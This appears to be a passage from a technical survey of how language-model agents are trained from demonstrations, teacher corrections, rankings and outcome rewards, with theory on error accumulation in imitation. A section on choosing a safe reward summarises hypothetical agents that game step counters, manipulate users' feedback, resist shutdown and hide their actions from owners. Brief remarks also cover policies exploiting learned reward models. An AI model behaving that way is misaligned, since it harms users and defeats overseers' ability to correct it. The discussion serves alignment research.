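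The teacher can also be the same model with extra information. Ji and colleagues let the agent act without hints, then trained it to match the predictions the same model makes with the recorded actions in its prompt. This method matched ActGuide-RL on GAIA but scored lower on WebWalkerQA (30.3% against 39.9%). They explain that because the agent acts without hints, the teacher can't provide targets for useful situations the agent never reaches.

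Ishmam and Marino (2026) note in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* that on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which the developers of the strongest closed models don't provide. Their method, WebKD, uses only text. The teacher reads a failed run by a web agent, finds the first mistake, and rewrites the agent's reasoning and actions from there.

Because the teacher's wording is unfamiliar to the student, ordinary training on these corrections mostly teaches the student to copy that wording, and the corrected actions account for only a few per cent of the loss. WebKD has the teacher write in the student's style and gives more weight to reasoning that makes the corrected action more probable. It improved success rates by 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points over cloning, reinforcement learning on results and other ways of using the teacher's edits.

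SCoRe, the method in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the teacher more sparingly. The teacher replaces only the first mistaken step, and the student continues alone. If the student fails again, the teacher corrects the next mistake, up to a limit of five corrections. A run enters the training data only if the student eventually succeeds, so a bad correction is unlikely to get through. One correction was enough for most tasks that needed help.

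SCoRe then adds reinforcement learning that starts just before the student's original mistake. The student gets the full reward for solving the task, a smaller one for matching the teacher's correction and a very small one for at least avoiding the original error.

The student had 7 billion parameters and the teacher 72 billion. On eight benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions, the student averaged 43.0 after cloning the teacher's runs and 46.1 after training on corrected runs. Adding the reinforcement learning stage raised the average to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1. When that stage started from the beginning of each task, the average was 48.4, about the same as the 48.2 for cloning followed by ordinary GRPO. Much of the teacher's value therefore came from identifying where in a task the student should start practicing.

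### Comparing the expert's action with the agent's

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, turn existing recordings into comparisons, which also show the agent what to avoid:

1. At each step of an expert's run, the untrained agent proposes an action of its own.
2. If it differs from the expert's, the two actions form a pair, in random order.
3. The agent reasons about which action is better and picks one. It earns a reward of 1 for picking the expert's.
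4. After this stage, the agent clones the expert's actions. It can then continue with reinforcement learning in the environment.

The comparison stage, ACT, needs neither an available expert nor an environment, because a program only has to check whether the agent picked the recorded action. IPR and CSO instead play out actions to see which lead to success. ACT assumes that the expert's action is better, which can be wrong. If the clerk searched by order number and the agent proposed searching by name, ACT would train the agent to prefer searching by order number even if both work equally well.

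Liu and colleagues tested ACT on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs. The first two columns are success rates and the third is an average score out of 100.

| Training | Chores | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Twice as much cloning | 84.8 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| ACT, then cloning | 89.8 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
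| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the same pairs, then both | 93.6 | 41.4 | 33.6 |
| ACT, then both | 96.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

Doubling the amount of cloning did little for science or chores, so extra training time doesn't explain the gains. ACT raised the average over the three benchmarks by 3.1 points when cloning and reinforcement learning followed, while DPO on the same pairs raised it by 1.4 points. Nearly half of the benefit may therefore have come from the comparisons themselves, and the rest from rewarding the agent for reasoning its way to the right choice.

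ACT also avoided the drop in GPQA score that cloning caused. The cloned model, trained only on household chores, fell from 51.5% to 44.6%, while the model that had completed only the ACT stage scored 53.4%.

### One objective for demonstrations and rankings

In standard RLHF, the reward model learns only from the rankings and not from the demonstrations. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, train one reward model on both. They maximise:

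α · (log-probability of the demonstrations) + (log-probability of the rankings)

The number α sets the weight of the demonstrations. The first term uses the probability that the best policy for the current reward, with the usual KL penalty, would produce the demonstrated runs. The second term uses the Bradley–Terry model of preference comparisons. Setting α to zero gives the usual reward modelling and reinforcement learning stages of RLHF. In practice, training on a demonstration raises the reward of the expert's run and lowers the reward of a run that the agent has just produced, so demonstrations also become comparisons between the expert's runs and the agent's.

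The paper illustrates the joint method's advantage with two equally good actions. Experts chose each action 50 times in 100 demonstrations, but judges preferred the first in six of ten comparisons. The joint method pools the evidence and chooses the first action with probability (50 + 6) / 110, or about 51%. RLHF starts from the even split in the demonstrations and then applies the reward from the ten comparisons, which raises the probability of choosing the first action to 60%.

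A stronger KL penalty would reduce this error, but it would not help in the paper's second case, where the first action appears in six of ten demonstrations and wins 50 of 100 comparisons. The comparisons give both actions the same reward, so RLHF still chooses the first action 60% of the time, as it learned from the demonstrations, while the joint method again chooses it 51% of the time.

In tests on three simulated robots, the joint method clearly outperformed RLHF. The set-up favoured it because the demonstrations came from a highly trained agent and the ranked runs came from poor and middling ones, so a reward model trained without the demonstrations missed the best data. The result is most relevant to developers who have a few excellent demonstrations and many rankings of mediocre attempts.

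### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

The harm done by mistakes in demonstrations depends on how the method uses them. Ji and colleagues inserted irrelevant actions into their hints to imitate the clutter in human recordings. The results barely changed with 10% noise, but with 20% the GAIA score fell from 35.9% to 29.1% and the WebWalkerQA score from 39.9% to 37.9%. The agent can ignore a useless hint, and training rewards it for the result, not for following the plan.

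Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, studied mistakes more systematically, using demonstrations that took little effort to produce. For each task in a small grid world, they asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write a program of simple rules, such as picking up a key when it is directly ahead. Running the program produces as many demonstrations as the agent needs. When a program walked in circles or alternated between two actions, the researchers described the failure to Claude and asked for a new version. They did this about six times for the longest task, so the method still took some human effort.

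Kadkol and Wong's main test was a task in which the agent finds a key, unlocks a door, drops the key and picks up a box in the next room, with a reward only at the end. They started with a correct program and replaced one or two of its eight skills with random actions. They then compared two ways of preparing an agent that learns action values, as Hester and colleagues' agent does.

The direct way was to train those values on the program's successful runs before practice began. The agent did about as well as the program at first, but practice then overwrote what it had copied, and its return fell almost to zero between 500,000 and one million steps. With one faulty skill, its return had recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7 after two million steps.

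The alternative, called value warmstart, uses the program to learn which situations are promising without learning which actions to take:

1. Clone the program's behaviour, using all its runs, including failures.
2. Let the clone act, and record the return it gets from each situation onwards.
3. Train a model to predict that return.
4. Give every action in a situation the same starting value, equal to the predicted return.

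For example, the agent then starts with a high value for holding the key near the door, but no preference between turning left and unlocking the door. With most single faults in the program, the agent's return reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps and did not collapse. The agent learned much more slowly when the program searched for the box at random, which cut the program's own return to about 0.2. When the program searched at random for both the door and the box, the agent's return levelled off at around 0.6. The return of an agent without any help stayed near zero throughout.

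Both kinds of agent also followed the faulty program for some of their exploratory moves during practice. The difference between them shows that the starting values matter, but their difference from the unaided agent is partly due to this continued guidance.

Random faults may also be easier to overcome than consistent ones. A program that presses buttons at random near a door will eventually open it. A clerk who always refunds before checking has a consistent fault, but the habit usually succeeds. Value warmstart would leave the agent free to check first, but the agent would learn to do so only if the task's reward made checking worthwhile.

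## The case for rewarding results instead

Most methods that learn from demonstrations still need a test of success if the agent is to outperform the expert. Some researchers conclude that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

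### The limit set by human judgement

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert approves an agent's proposed action, or picks the best of several, before anyone knows what it would lead to. An agent trained on these judgments can't learn a strategy that its raters undervalue, however well it works.

Suppose the usual way of handling refund complaints succeeds in 80% of cases, and an agent finds an odd-looking procedure that succeeds in 95%. If judges who read the two plans prefer the familiar one 70% of the time, a reward model will score the familiar one about 0.85 higher, and training will make the agent use the better one less often. A program that inspects the accounts afterwards would give the new procedure an average reward of 0.95 and the old one 0.80.

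Imitation has a similar limit. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have approached physics in Newtonian terms, and that moving beyond Newton took experiments. Their main examples of learning from experience are AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go, and AlphaProof, which in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In both cases, a program could judge every result perfectly. Even so, AlphaProof started from demonstrations, about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, before generating 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

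People can recognise good work without being able to produce it, so Silver and Sutton go too far when they write that agents trained with human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips by comparing clips of its movements, and people preferred WebGPT's best answers to those written by its human demonstrators.

Silver and Sutton object more to the timing of the judgement than to ranking itself. If someone eats a cake and reports that it was tasty, they count that report as a grounded reward, meaning one that measures the consequences of an action. The same person could also eat two cakes and say which was better. In the shopping experiment, most of the harm disappeared when the simulated customers ranked conversations after learning what they had bought.

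### Letting users shape the reward

Other grounded rewards include exam results for a language tutor and the measured strength of a new material. No single measurement would suit every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that turns the agent's interactions with the user and the world into one number. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.

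The agent learns to maximise the current combination of signals, while the user's satisfaction gradually changes that combination. A shop could begin by rewarding correct refunds, then add a penalty for repeat complaints if customers seemed unhappy. A little human feedback could therefore direct a lot of independent practice. Silver and Sutton only sketch this idea and present no experiment to support it.

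They also want agents to learn continuously over months or years instead of in separate short tasks. Both have since started companies to pursue such ideas. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Sutton's company, Oak Lab.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Developers already reward results in a more limited way, on tasks that have a clear end and a check. Many use GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO normally trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go, and gives credit for doing better than predicted. GRPO does without this network and compares each attempt with the others in its group. In the earlier example with four refund attempts, the credit was simply the reward minus the group's average. The standard form of GRPO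 also divides by the standard deviation, which gives the advantage of attempt i:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose two of eight refund attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that these figures depend on a convention. Programs that divide by seven instead of eight when calculating the standard deviation give +1.62 and −0.54.

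GRPO also limits how much the policy can change in response to one batch of attempts. For each token, it maximises:

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote it, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. If ε is 0.2, a token from a successful attempt gets no further credit once it is 20% more probable than when the agent wrote it.

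Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on tasks where nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. In a group of eight attempts, a lone success gets +2.65, while each of four successes gets +1.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can magnify a grader's mistakes, as Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rufus-Air* when they trained an open-weight model at Amazon. Their search agent made 16 attempts at each question, and a language model graded the answers. If one answer scored higher than 15 equal ones, it got an advantage of +3.75, whether it led by 1.0 or 0.1. When the team only subtracted the mean, the agent did better at every matched test during training, scoring 55.8 to 64.8 instead of 49.7 to 58.7.

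### When every attempt fails

The agent learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail or all succeed. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0, so programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is 0. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) leaves such groups out of training.

These groups can be very common. Before training their search agent, Chang and colleagues had it try each candidate question eight times. It never solved 15.5% of the questions and always solved 31.4%, so at that point it would have learned nothing from nearly half of them. They kept only the questions it had solved one, two or three times.

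Demonstrations help by making the first successes more frequent. If imitating them raises an agent's success rate from one in 1,000 attempts to one in ten, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from under 1% to 57%. *Orchard* (2026) found that reinforcement learning worked better and more steadily for an agent that operates graphical interfaces when the model had first imitated a teacher's runs.

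Rewarding results also has a limit, since it can't reinforce what the agent never does. When Chang and colleagues trained their model on programming problems, the share it solved in one attempt rose by 7.3 percentage points, to 75.9%, but the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose by only 2.3 points, to 87.4%. Much of the gain came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve sometimes. These problems needed only a single reply, however. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that on multi-turn tasks, trained agents kept their lead over the original models even when both had many attempts.

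### A recipe with all three signals

Chang and colleagues used demonstrations, outcome rewards and preference scores to train one model. They started from a public base model with 106 billion parameters and trained it in eight stages, each continuing from the last.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on nine million public examples. About a third of the training tokens came from agent data, and other language models had written many of the demonstrations. This stage gave the model enough early successes for the later rewards to reinforce. Three stages of reinforcement learning followed, on reasoning, programming and following instructions, then three stages of agent training and finally RLHF. The table shows how the last four stages changed results on one of their target benchmarks.

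| Stage | Source of the reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | Program inspects the final database | Tau2-Retail, simulated customer service | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Software tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | Language model compares the answer with a known one | BrowseComp, difficult web searches | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Reward model trained on rankings | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

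The general agent stage closely resembles the refund task. The agent uses tools that change a database, and at the end a program gives 1 if the database is in the right state and 0 if not. A pass or fail carries at most 1 bit of information, the same as a ranking of two runs, but a program can grade far more runs than people can compare. This stage ran 3,072 attempts per training step for 68 steps, or about 209,000 in all. WebGPT's contractors needed roughly 3,600 hours to make 21,500 comparisons.

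Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily the model could game each reward. They put RLHF last because a learned reward model is especially easy to exploit, and a short final stage gives the policy less time to do so. They also used RLHF only for ordinary chat prompts, because the reward model couldn't reliably judge agent tasks. They relied on checks of results to train most of the model's actions.

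The benchmark results only partly support Silver and Sutton. The general agent stage produced a large gain, but the model already solved 65.6% of the SWE-bench tasks before the coding agent stage. The original developer's finished version of the same base model solved 50.6%. The supervised stage included about 549,000 coding-agent examples, which probably account for much of that lead. The coding agent stage added 2.2 points, but the final model was back at 65.6%. The team stopped the coding agent stage when its compute ran out, so longer training might have achieved more.

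### Other orders and combinations

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar training order for another open-weight model: demonstrations, reasoning, agent tasks, then general training towards a style that people like. Its developers finish with on-policy distillation to restore abilities the model lost during these stages.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a much smaller model that went through RLHF straight after supervised fine-tuning and through agent training last. The share of agent data during fine-tuning rose from 5.7% to 29.5% and then to 68.9%. Unreliable steps stayed in the demonstrations as context, but the model was not trained to produce them, so it could learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

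*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) combines reward models, automatic checks and task success in a single stage of reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2* (2025) also combines signals. The developers trained the model on synthetic agent data, then in real and synthetic environments. For general requests, the model ranked its own replies by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. According to a summary of the work, the developers kept improving the model's judgement with tasks whose answers a program could check.

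### Tasks without a checker

A program can check an account balance, but not whether an apology is tactful or a research report is useful. For such tasks, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to score the agent's work. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) gives each task fixed, weighted criteria, including whether the agent fulfilled the request, chose suitable tools and entered the right parameters. These scores can distinguish between failures. An agent that found both duplicate charges but refunded the wrong one would score higher than one that never opened the account, so an agent could still learn from a group of eight failed attempts.

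Rewarding results can also involve ranking. *QUEST* (2026) trains research agents on open-ended questions by having a judge compare each response with a reference answer and converting the comparison into a reward. A second reward depends on whether the agent's citations support its claims.

Such methods extend reinforcement learning to more tasks, but they bring back the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid, because the judge decides whether a report looks good before anyone has relied on it. The choice of criteria also affects how the model writes. When Chang and colleagues added criteria for optional qualities, their model wrote long, repetitive replies to meet as many of them as possible. The replies became shorter when the researchers scored only what a reply had to contain.

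A shop could instead wait to see whether the customer complains again within a month. But GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, and a real customer brings each complaint only once. The shop would need either a realistic simulation or a method that learns from single attempts. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from the physical world takes time, and think this could limit how fast AI improves itself.

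### Rare rewards on long tasks

A reward at the end of a long task carries little information if success is rare. When an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts, each result carries about 0.08 bits on average. Each result also takes a lot of computation, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before the tests run.

One remedy is to start with shorter attempts. *Orchard* first limits the agent to 15 steps, then allows 30 once the agent stops improving. Another remedy is to reward progress during the attempt. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives separate rewards for the final result, each stage of the work and each tool call. It uses Lean, a formal proof language, to make these rewards checkable. The paper describes reliable rewards for the steps of long runs as an unsolved problem. *RubricEM* (2026) rewards each stage of work on research reports, where progress is a matter of judgement.

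Chang and colleagues used no rewards for intermediate progress in any of the three agent stages. Their search agent even improved at long searches, with its success rate on attempts of more than 45 tool calls rising from 24% to 43% during training. But they had already removed the questions it never solved, so this doesn't show that rewarding only the final result is enough for tasks the agent can't yet solve.

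### Whether anyone can choose a safe reward

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will learn mainly through reinforcement learning. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such an AI safe.

Byrnes applies the argument to the fitness example. An agent rewarded for the steps a user's tracker records could attach the tracker to a machine that shakes it. A powerful enough agent could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. Adding the user's feedback to the reward would give the agent a reason to pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

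Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct the reward over time. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause distress, the system would detect this and change the agent's goal before much harm was done. They compare this with the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and acknowledge that such corrections can't guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes replies that adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every available mixture would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous. Byrnes also argues that people can correct an agent only while they can still see and stop what it is doing. For example, if a shop penalised an agent for repeat complaints, the agent might learn to make the complaint form hard to find. The owner could notice and change the reward, but a much more capable agent could foresee this and hide what it had done.

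It is less clear how far this applies to current agents. Byrnes thinks today's language models take most of their behaviour from human text, which makes their apparent kindness some evidence of good conduct. The recipes above also use rewards on tasks that end after a limited number of steps, whereas Silver and Sutton want agents to pursue goals for years. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that these failures will return in more powerful systems because their reward functions will be written in code, not natural language. But developers who use rubrics already write part of the reward in natural language. Byrnes doubts that putting a learned judge inside the reward would solve the problem, because the agent could look for ways to exploit the judge.

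Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, though nobody has found one. Rewarding only what happens in the next hour might remove the agent's reason to resist control over the long term, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope to gain from experience.

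## Whether errors accumulate when a procedure is imitated

In imitation, the agent learns only from what an expert did, so its designers don't have to choose a safe reward. The main objection is that small errors may accumulate over a long task, because each mistake takes the agent further from the situations it trained on (distribution shift). Supporters of practice therefore argue that agents should act for themselves during training. Theorists have since found conditions under which errors don't accumulate this way, and a few experiments have tested how much the problem matters for language-model agents.

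### The quadratic bound

Let ε be the probability that a cloned policy makes a mistake at a given step, measured in the situations the expert reaches, and let H be the horizon. Each step costs nothing if it goes well and at most 1 if it goes badly. The chance that the policy makes its first mistake at any particular step is then at most ε. After that it is in unfamiliar situations, and in the worst case it fails at every remaining step too. A first mistake at step 1 costs H, a first mistake at step 2 costs H − 1, and so on:

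expected extra cost ≤ ε · [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = ε · H(H + 1)/2

If ε is 1%, the worst case is 0.55 for a task of ten steps and 50.5 for a task of 100 steps. Ross and colleagues give the bound in the simpler form εH² and note that errors do accumulate this fast in some problems. In one of their examples, a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. By their formula, a learner that errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item will make about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions when it has to continue from its own output.

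Now suppose that an expert labels the situations the learner itself reaches, as in DAgger, and that training brings the error rate in those situations down to ε. The bound becomes:

expected extra cost ≤ u · H · ε

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound can be derived by starting with the expert doing the whole task, then handing it over to the learner one step at a time. Each of the H handovers adds cost only when the learner errs, and then at most u. With ε at 1%, H at 100 and u at 2, the extra cost is at most 2.

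This linear growth depends on mistakes being easy to correct. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic again. For example, an expert's labels help little if the payment system can't reverse a wrong refund.

The two bounds also define ε differently. A learner usually reaches a wider range of situations than the expert does, so a low error rate is harder to achieve across the learner's situations. Lyu and colleagues prove a linear bound for SCoRe, in which a teacher corrects the student's first mistake, but they assume that the student already has a low error rate in the situations it reaches.

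### A task of 100 steps

Many agent tasks produce a single result, at the end. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, and any mistake ruins the task, it succeeds in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and it succeeds in about 61% of attempts (0.995¹⁰⁰). If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds in about 90%.

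This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, that every unrepaired mistake ruins the task, and that repairs take no extra steps. Each of these assumptions can be false. For example, if mistakes can ruin the task at only 20 of the 100 steps, the agent succeeds 82% of the time without repairing anything.

When a single unrepaired mistake is enough to fail a task, later mistakes make no difference. Distribution shift then does harm mainly by making repairs less likely. The quadratic bound doesn't apply to such tasks, because a run can fail only once, so the same argument gives a failure probability of at most εH. The bound is quadratic for tasks in which losses keep accumulating after the first mistake, as when a car has left the road.

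### A result that does not depend on the horizon

Even linear growth suggests that longer tasks need more demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under certain conditions they don't. With probability at least 1 − δ:

expert's average reward − learner's average reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this bound, n is the number of demonstrated runs, R is the highest total reward possible in a run, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The bound does not contain H, the number of steps in a run. If R is 1, |Π| is one million and δ is 5%, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, whether each run has five steps or 500.

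The theorem has five conditions:

- The learner minimises the usual loss for behaviour cloning, called the log loss.
- One of the policies the learner can choose is exactly the expert's.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.
- The total reward stays within R however long the run is. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals H and the bound grows linearly.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with H, and so does the bound.

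The proof treats each run as a whole instead of step by step. Until the learner first departs from the expert, both face exactly the same situations, so the chance of a departure somewhere in the run is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting. A bound on that chance in the expert's runs therefore also holds in the learner's. A run without a departure gets the same reward as the expert, and a run with one gets at most R less. Minimising the log loss over whole runs makes departures rarer as n grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on H.

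This is consistent with the 37% in the earlier example. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually fail a task with 100 critical steps. The theorem implies that the error rate doesn't stay at 1% as runs get longer, because a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same policy. The chance of a first departure at any one step therefore falls, on average.

Foster and colleagues also showed that when these conditions hold and every step can earn a reward, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on this dependence on the horizon for every set of policies. They still expect corrections to help in practice, and they built a two-step task to show one reason. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action makes up for any first one. Cloning needs a lot of data to copy the first action, while a learner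 that receives corrections can ignore the first action and learn the second.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theorem. With the total reward held to the same scale, a simulated walking figure and a player of the Atari game Beamrider fell no further behind the expert as runs got longer. The gap grew in a task where a model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. Longer sequences need a more complicated expert in that task, so the learner has more to learn. In every experiment the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

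Two of the conditions often fail for agents. Clerks don't always handle identical complaints in the same way, and with a variable expert the guaranteed gap can shrink as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. More seriously, a small model may be unable to represent a large teacher's policy, and a recording may leave out something the clerk knew. If even the best available policy errs at some fraction of the expert's steps, the gap can again include a term that grows with H. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) found that, in this case, avoiding error amplification is possible in principle, but efficient algorithms can do so only up to a limit.

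### Robots and continuous actions

A model can reproduce a tool call exactly, but with continuous actions, such as steering angles, it departs slightly from the expert at almost every step. The argument about runs without a departure then no longer helps, and the outcome depends on whether small deviations fade or grow. A deviation of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 10% at each step passes one metre after 97 steps.

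*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such exponential growth can occur even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the system is stable by itself, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away quickly. In some such tasks, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors exponentially larger than its errors on the demonstrations. This holds for any method that trains the imitator on the demonstrations alone.

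The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate neither expert well. A learner that copies the demonstrations closely therefore risks destabilising the real system. In a simulation of such a task, random inputs and no input did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because their errors didn't accumulate.

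These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also used continuous actions, and its results didn't deteriorate. But a low training error is weak evidence that a robot will work. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) suggests that training can move back and forth between policies that amplify their errors and policies that don't, even though all of them imitate almost perfectly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models for robots and other machines, recommends testing a policy on full tasks as well as measuring how well it predicts recorded actions.

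*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robotics researchers already used. In the first, action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without checking the situation in between. If the system is stable by itself, deviations die away during the chunk, whereas a policy that reacts at every step can amplify them because each reaction is slightly wrong. With long enough chunks, errors no longer grow exponentially.

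If the system isn't stable by itself, like a robot that falls over without constant correction, no way of learning from ordinary demonstrations is enough in the worst case. The second remedy is to add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording, so the data shows how the expert recovers from them. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require the expert to label the learner's mistakes in repeated rounds. On one simulated running robot, large enough disturbances worked about as well as methods with such rounds.

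Language-model agents choose from a finite set of tokens even when they move a mouse, and a click that is a few pixels off usually still hits the button. The results on exponential error growth are therefore more of a concern for robots than for software agents.

### Drift in software agents

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured distribution shift in agents that fix software bugs. They took two agents trained by cloning Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran them and Claude 50 times each on ten tasks. A separate model converted each run's history up to each turn into a list of numbers, and the team used these to measure how far the agents' histories were from Claude's. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then kept rising more slowly. Two random sets of Claude's own runs stayed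 close together.

The student agents had clearly drifted from the expert, but the measure doesn't distinguish a mistake from a different route to the same solution. A better test is whether training on situations the students themselves reach improves results. The team let a student start each task and had the expert take over at a random turn within the first 30. They kept the runs that passed the software tests and trained the student only on the expert's part.

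The larger student, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified after being trained to imitate 2,000 of Claude's runs. It was then trained on another 1,922 runs and solved 39.0%. The expert took over from the student in half of these runs and completed the other half entirely by itself. Training instead on 2,000 runs entirely by the expert gave a score 4.6 percentage points lower. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so this is moderate evidence that corrections help. The best model, which solved 40.0%, used both kinds of data, so complete demonstrations were still useful.

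The large student did much worse when it practiced without an expert. Its performance fell severely when Lauffer and colleagues trained it on its own successful runs. When they trained it on both its own and the expert's parts of the takeover runs, it solved only 31.8% of tasks. The student's successful runs included bad habits, such as reading the same file in small pieces over many turns. But training on successful runs only imitates successes, and the experiment didn't test reinforcement learning, which also uses failures.

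An agent's input includes its own earlier messages, so it can drift even when the software it is working on is in a normal state. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the growing history with the current subtask, the latest observation and a short summary of progress. They report that with this input, cloning alone beat earlier methods, including ETO, which also learns from failed runs, on simulated science experiments and household chores. Shorter inputs may have reduced the drift, but the team also divided the tasks into demonstrated subtasks, which could explain much of the gain.

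### What practice improves

If errors are the main problem on long tasks, practice could help by making them rarer or by making agents better at recovering from them. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, by Kejian Zhu and colleagues, separates these two effects. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared it with the original model on two tasks in which they could score every action. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and a program can calculate the exact value of each move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests failed and revises it, so the share of tests passed is the score for each turn.

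The team collected equal numbers of situations from both models' runs and had each model propose 16 actions in every situation. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of situations in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. The team then introduced errors by having a smaller model damage the program in DeepCoder-MT and by making a random move away from the goal in FrozenLake. After these errors, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. When both models continued to the end from the same errors, the trained model succeeded more often, at 38.5% versus 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT and 51.3% versus 38.6% in FrozenLake.

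Zhu and colleagues describe the artificial errors as proxies, and they also tested 191 failed tool calls that the models had made themselves on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, and the original corrected 27.2%. In terms of the 100-step example, training seems to have increased the share of mistakes the agent repairs more than it increased the 99%.

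Repairing errors uses up turns, so the advantage should shrink when fewer turns are allowed. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the normal turn limit and with the full limit. InterCode-SQL is a set of database tasks. BudgetMix is the team's variant of the training, described below.

| Task | Original, quarter | GRPO, quarter | BudgetMix, quarter | Original, full | GRPO, full | BudgetMix, full |
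|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With few turns, ordinary training gave no advantage on any of the four tasks. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible within the shorter limit, but every DeepCoder-MT problem can in principle be solved in one turn, and the trained model still did worse than the original on that task. During training on DeepCoder-MT, where the agent could try again and so had less need to be right the first time, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average score of single actions fell by 0.097.

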